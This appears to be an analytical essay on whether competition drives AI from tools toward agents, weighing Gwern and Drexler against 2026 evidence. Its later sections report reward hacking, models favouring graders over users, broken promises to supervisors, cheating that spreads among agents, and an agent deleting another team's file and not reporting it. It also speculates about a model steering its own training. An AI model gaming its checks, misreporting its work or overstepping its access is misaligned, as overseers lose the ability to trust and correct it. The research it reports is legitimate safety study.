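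*Tools versus agents*, an early reply to Karnofsky, quotes his general definition of the two kinds of system. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. If someone asked for a way to prevent human suffering and the calculation produced two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases, a person using a tool could reject the first. Karnofsky thought that programmers can nearly always separate calculating an action from carrying it out, and that a tool would have no reason to trick its user.

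A tool that can't carry out its plans might still plan many steps ahead. Bengio's Scientist AI is more restricted, since it also has no preferences about outcomes.

### Gwern's reply

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tools will lose to agents, partly because people are slow. Imagine a job that takes an hour, with the AI working for 54 minutes and a person checking the result for six. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the job still takes about six and a half minutes, and nearly all of that is the check. In general, if *h* is the person's share of the original time and the AI becomes *k* times faster, then

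speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k) < 1/h

If *h* is a tenth, the job can go at most ten times faster. In this example, dropping the check would make it about 12 times faster still, so the temptation to drop it grows as the AI improves.

The human check may also become less useful. Gwern says that in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, by about 2007 more and more games were being decided by the human partner's mistakes, including slips of the mouse. He points out that people want to reach their destination more than they want directions. He allows that regulation or fear of rare disasters might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

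He also argues that agents learn better. A system can learn to choose which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to train on, how to design its network and which experiments to run. Gwern expects a system that learns to make these choices to beat one whose designers made them in advance. Random movements of a robot arm, for instance, would hardly ever include a successful grip, so a record of them would teach a passive learner little about gripping. A robot that tries its best movement, learns from the result and tries again can make progress.

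The robot is a good example, but many of the other choices on his list don't require an agent in P3's sense. One of them is attention, a mechanism that gives some parts of an input more weight than others. It is now standard in language models, and the chess network that learned passively from Stockfish's evaluations used it too. An engineer's automatic schedule of training data also adapts to a learner without making the learner an agent. So Gwern gives good reasons to expect adaptive systems to learn better, which is close to P1, but to conclude that these systems are agents, he counts every adaptive choice as an action.

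Gwern concedes that such systems are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. They may also need more data overall, because some of the data goes into learning how to choose. He expects them to do better in the end, with an advantage that probably grows as datasets get bigger and tasks get harder.

### The "trivial proof"

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so everything a tool can do is also open to an agent. Write J(π) for how well a policy π performs. Then

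max J(π) over agent policies ≥ max J(π) over tool policies

because the set of agent policies contains the set of tool policies. This is correct, but it allows a tie, as Gwern acknowledges. It also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while a developer has to choose between systems that training has actually produced. Gwern therefore adds two assumptions: that exploration pays for itself, and that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

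Exploration pays for itself if *N*, the number of times the agent uses what it has learned, is large enough that

N × (gain per use) > cost of exploring

Suppose a warehouse robot breaks 200 boxes while it works out a method that saves one box a day. If the warehouse changes its layout every six months, the robot never makes up the loss, and a fixed routine would have been better. Software companies can usually make up the losses from experimenting easily, because a program can practise in a simulation and the company can then sell millions of copies. This is much harder in medicine, where a failed experiment may kill someone.

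There is some evidence that current models sometimes act when they would do better not to. In the crystal experiments by Yang and colleagues, being able to intervene made GPT-5.2 better at finding causes but worse at predicting. By the logic of the proof, this option should never have made its predictions worse, because it could have ignored it. Better training may fix this, but until it does, an agent can do worse than a tool on a particular job even though a perfect agent wouldn't.

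### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that very capable AI could take the form of many services, each with a limited job. Translation is his example of a service that could become superhuman and remain safe. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the collection could keep improving and eventually cover nearly every task. Drexler expects some of the services to be agents, but doesn't think progress depends on them.

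His answer to the problem of slow human checkers is that people can guide and monitor AI research from outside its central loop, so the work doesn't stop while they look at it. In the hour-long job, the checker could inspect a sample of finished work while the AI starts the next task. This is a good answer when mistakes can be fixed afterwards, but it wouldn't help with an action that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment to a thief.

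Drexler also argues that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. This seems plausible where such decisions are rare, since a company loses little time if its board spends a week choosing the company's aims. And he points out that developers can pool the experience of many systems and learn from it centrally, as they do with self-driving cars, so that a car can benefit from exploration it didn't do.

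Drexler acknowledged that more work was needed on how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging in a collection of services. The AI agents of 2026 partly fit both views. A person gives a coding agent a bounded task, as Drexler expected, but the agent may then spend hours choosing its own steps, as Gwern expected. Drexler's position would become hard to defend if customers kept preferring systems that take on longer and vaguer assignments, until people made hardly any of the decisions.

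### What "regardless of intent" covers

Competition could lead to agents in three ways that P4 doesn't distinguish. Developers may knowingly build agents because agents sell better or learn better. Training a system on its own attempts may cause it to pursue a goal nobody specified. A system may also come to steer its own learning. Only the last two would bypass the developers' intentions.

Developers who build agents knowingly may still regret the overall result. Suppose two companies each earn 3 if neither sells agents and 2 if both do, while a company that sells them alone earns 4 and leaves its rival with 1. Each company earns 1 more by selling agents, whatever the other does. Competition therefore leads both to sell them deliberately and earn 2, although both would have preferred to earn 3. A rule that stopped both from selling agents could make them better off, but a company that held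 back alone would earn less.

### Agents that developers build on purpose

The industry has moved quickly toward agents. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that the models of 2023 weren't powerful enough to act coherently as agents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says that AI models could hardly program four years earlier but now produce most of the major AI companies' code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes agents as ubiquitous in modern work and cites a 2025 finding that 37.2% of conversations with one popular assistant concerned computing and mathematical occupations. That figure shows a large demand for help with software, though it doesn't separate agents from ordinary chat.

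The commercial incentive to build agents is enormous if companies' own estimates are even roughly right. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that before its stock market debut, Anthropic was telling people its potential market was worth $30 trillion. That figure was a sales pitch and covers all the company's products, but it's hard to see how a company could earn anything like that from systems that only give advice.

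No leading developer seems to have given up building agents. The closest case of restraint is a delay, which Lotz (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei, its CEO, called this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continued, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

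P4's prediction has therefore come true so far, at least for agents that developers build deliberately. This fits Gwern's economic argument but is weaker evidence for his claim that agents learn better, because companies would have built agents for their customers even if agency did nothing for learning.

### Goals that nobody specified

Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever behavior earns a high score, which may not be what the engineers wanted. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four artificial games, each with a different loophole. In one, the model could tamper with its own reward, and in another, it graded itself. The models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

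A model that uses a loophole may have learned only a narrow trick. To find out whether training had produced something broader, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They used two ways of writing the same piece of Python code, a loop and a more compact form called a list comprehension. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks according to which graders reward comprehensions while users prefer loops. A second copy learned the reverse. Neither copy could please both parties, so the researchers could measure which one it sided with:

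grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards them) − (rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards loops)

If the copies used comprehensions in 80% and 30% of their answers, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both parties would have a gap of about zero. In other versions, the conflict was between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, or between the grader and an invented European law.

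Højmark and colleagues applied the test to several stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as training went on. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed close to zero. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found it couldn't finish the job without it. Whether the version from late in training kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders reward honesty or finishing the job. The early version's behaviour depended on this much less.

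This is the best evidence so far that training can produce goal pursuit nobody asked for. The engineers chose the rewards, but they didn't ask the model to find out what its grader would reward and put that ahead of the user's wishes. The measure also gave plausible results for models with known behavior. A model that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had deliberately trained to exploit its rewards had a gap of 86 points on comprehensions, compared with 33 for the original. However, the o3 results come from a single run aimed at capability, before any safety training, so they don't show how much of the tendency would remain in a finished product.

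They also don't show what the model ultimately wants, if it wants anything. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that training could also favour a model that wants each of its actions reinforced, or one that wants people to keep using it regardless of its reward. Models with these different goals could behave similarly in training and quite differently later.

Similar behaviour has appeared outside experiments designed to find it. METR investigated an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 and found that agents had sought information about how their evaluation was scored.

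### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another without further training. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could pass that test only by a trick its instructions forbade. Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced much of the increase to a sentence in the team instructions that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated when given that sentence, while four of 68 agents in teams cheated when it was removed.

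Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too. Rejecting cheats offered limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. Three rounds after the first cheat began to spread, 12% of agents were cheating in networks with warnings, compared with 30% in networks without them. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated.

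These experiments are strong evidence of unintended behaviour but weaker evidence of unintended goals. The instructions implied that passing the tests mattered, and many agents may simply have copied a teammate's cheat after seeing that it worked. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat then cheated on a new problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. But the rate was only 39% when a fresh agent took over with just the first agent's notes, so most of the effect seems to have come from the conversation rather than from any lasting change in the model.

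### Do design choices still matter?

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 0.8%. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. He also describes a case in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

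All these models can work as agents, but they cheat at different rates, so agency alone doesn't determine how often a system cheats. The developer alone doesn't determine it either, since two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. The differences presumably come partly from how each model was trained, but the tracker can't show which training choices mattered, because the models also differ in size, age and ability.

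Rankings of models may not carry over to other settings either. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid notes, however, that another team found an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copying cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A low cheating score can also mislead. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model seeking its grader's approval may do well on tests of good behaviour for that reason.

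An experiment that changes one thing about training is more informative. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved in other ways. When the researchers told the model that this kind of cheating was acceptable, the most blatant misbehaviour almost disappeared. This result shows that a developer can change what a model learns from reward without giving up reinforcement learning. Anthropic now uses the technique in training Claude.

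So design choices affect how an agent behaves, which is somewhat reassuring about the effects of competition. But a well-behaved agent is still an agent, so this doesn't count against P4.

### Systems that steer their own learning

AI now does a good deal of the work of building AI. In September, Amodei wrote that this had been speeding up progress drastically since about the summer. Some of the work involves choosing data. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei says that Anthropic and other companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data and to make their chips' calculations more efficient. In the most extreme case, a model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding, and the successor would do the same. Amodei wrote in November that AI couldn't yet do this but might be able to soon.

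To steer its own learning, a system must influence its own later parameters, or those of its successor, and make its choices because of that influence. The language model that rated web pages for the FineWeb dataset affected what other models learned, and the coding agent in ENPIRE redesigned a robot's training. Neither steered its own learning, because people had set the aim and a different system did the learning. SEAL, which learned to write its own study notes, comes closest among the published systems, but its developers designed it to do that, and it looked only one round ahead.

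A system could also influence its training without permission. A model that tampers with its reward changes what it learns next, whether or not it means to. A model with a goal of its own might please the grader so that training doesn't change that goal. Højmark and colleagues count this as a form of reward-seeking, but their test can't distinguish it from wanting approval for its own sake. There doesn't yet seem to be a public case of a system taking control of its training in this way.

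Control might also pass to a system gradually. Engineers could let a model choose the data filters, then the experiments, then the tests for comparing the results. If it were usually right, they would probably check less each time, and eventually they might lose the skill to check, as Gwern thinks drivers do when they follow a satnav. Each step would be deliberate, but nobody would have decided that the model should run its own training. This is speculation about where current practice could lead. Drexler would reply that specialised tools can automate research without any of them becoming an agent, and a company could choose to organise its research that way.

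### Pressures in the other direction

Agents cost more to train and run than tools, and on some jobs they won't be worth the extra cost. Liability could add to that cost. Suppose an agent earns a company an extra $2 per task but has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $5,000 of damage. The expected damage is $5 per task, so a company that had to pay for all of it would stick with a tool. If it had to pay only a fifth, its expected loss would be $1, less than the $2 gain, and it would sell the agent. Liability has limits, though. High-frequency trading firms pay for their own mistakes, and Gwern observes that they still can't have many people checking trades.

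In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks that competition can encourage caution. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", but admits that it works best for a company in the lead, and that such a company also speeds up the whole field. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives can lead to a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself, especially when the proposal comes from the head of the company that is winning. He also denies that any particular future for AI is inevitable, since regulation changes what is profitable.

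Amodei's November essay calls for legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators much the same access as employees. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future models, and a government agency could extend that wait. According to Lotz, Anthropic will try its own 14-day wait in the meantime.

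The wait is aimed at the cycle in which each model helps to build the next. It would give evaluators time to look for unspecified goals before a model could affect its successor, but it would not stop companies from selling agents. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. For a 14-day wait, the estimated delays are about two weeks and four weeks. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

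Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. A law that applied only to American companies would solve the two-company problem within America but leave the same problem between countries.
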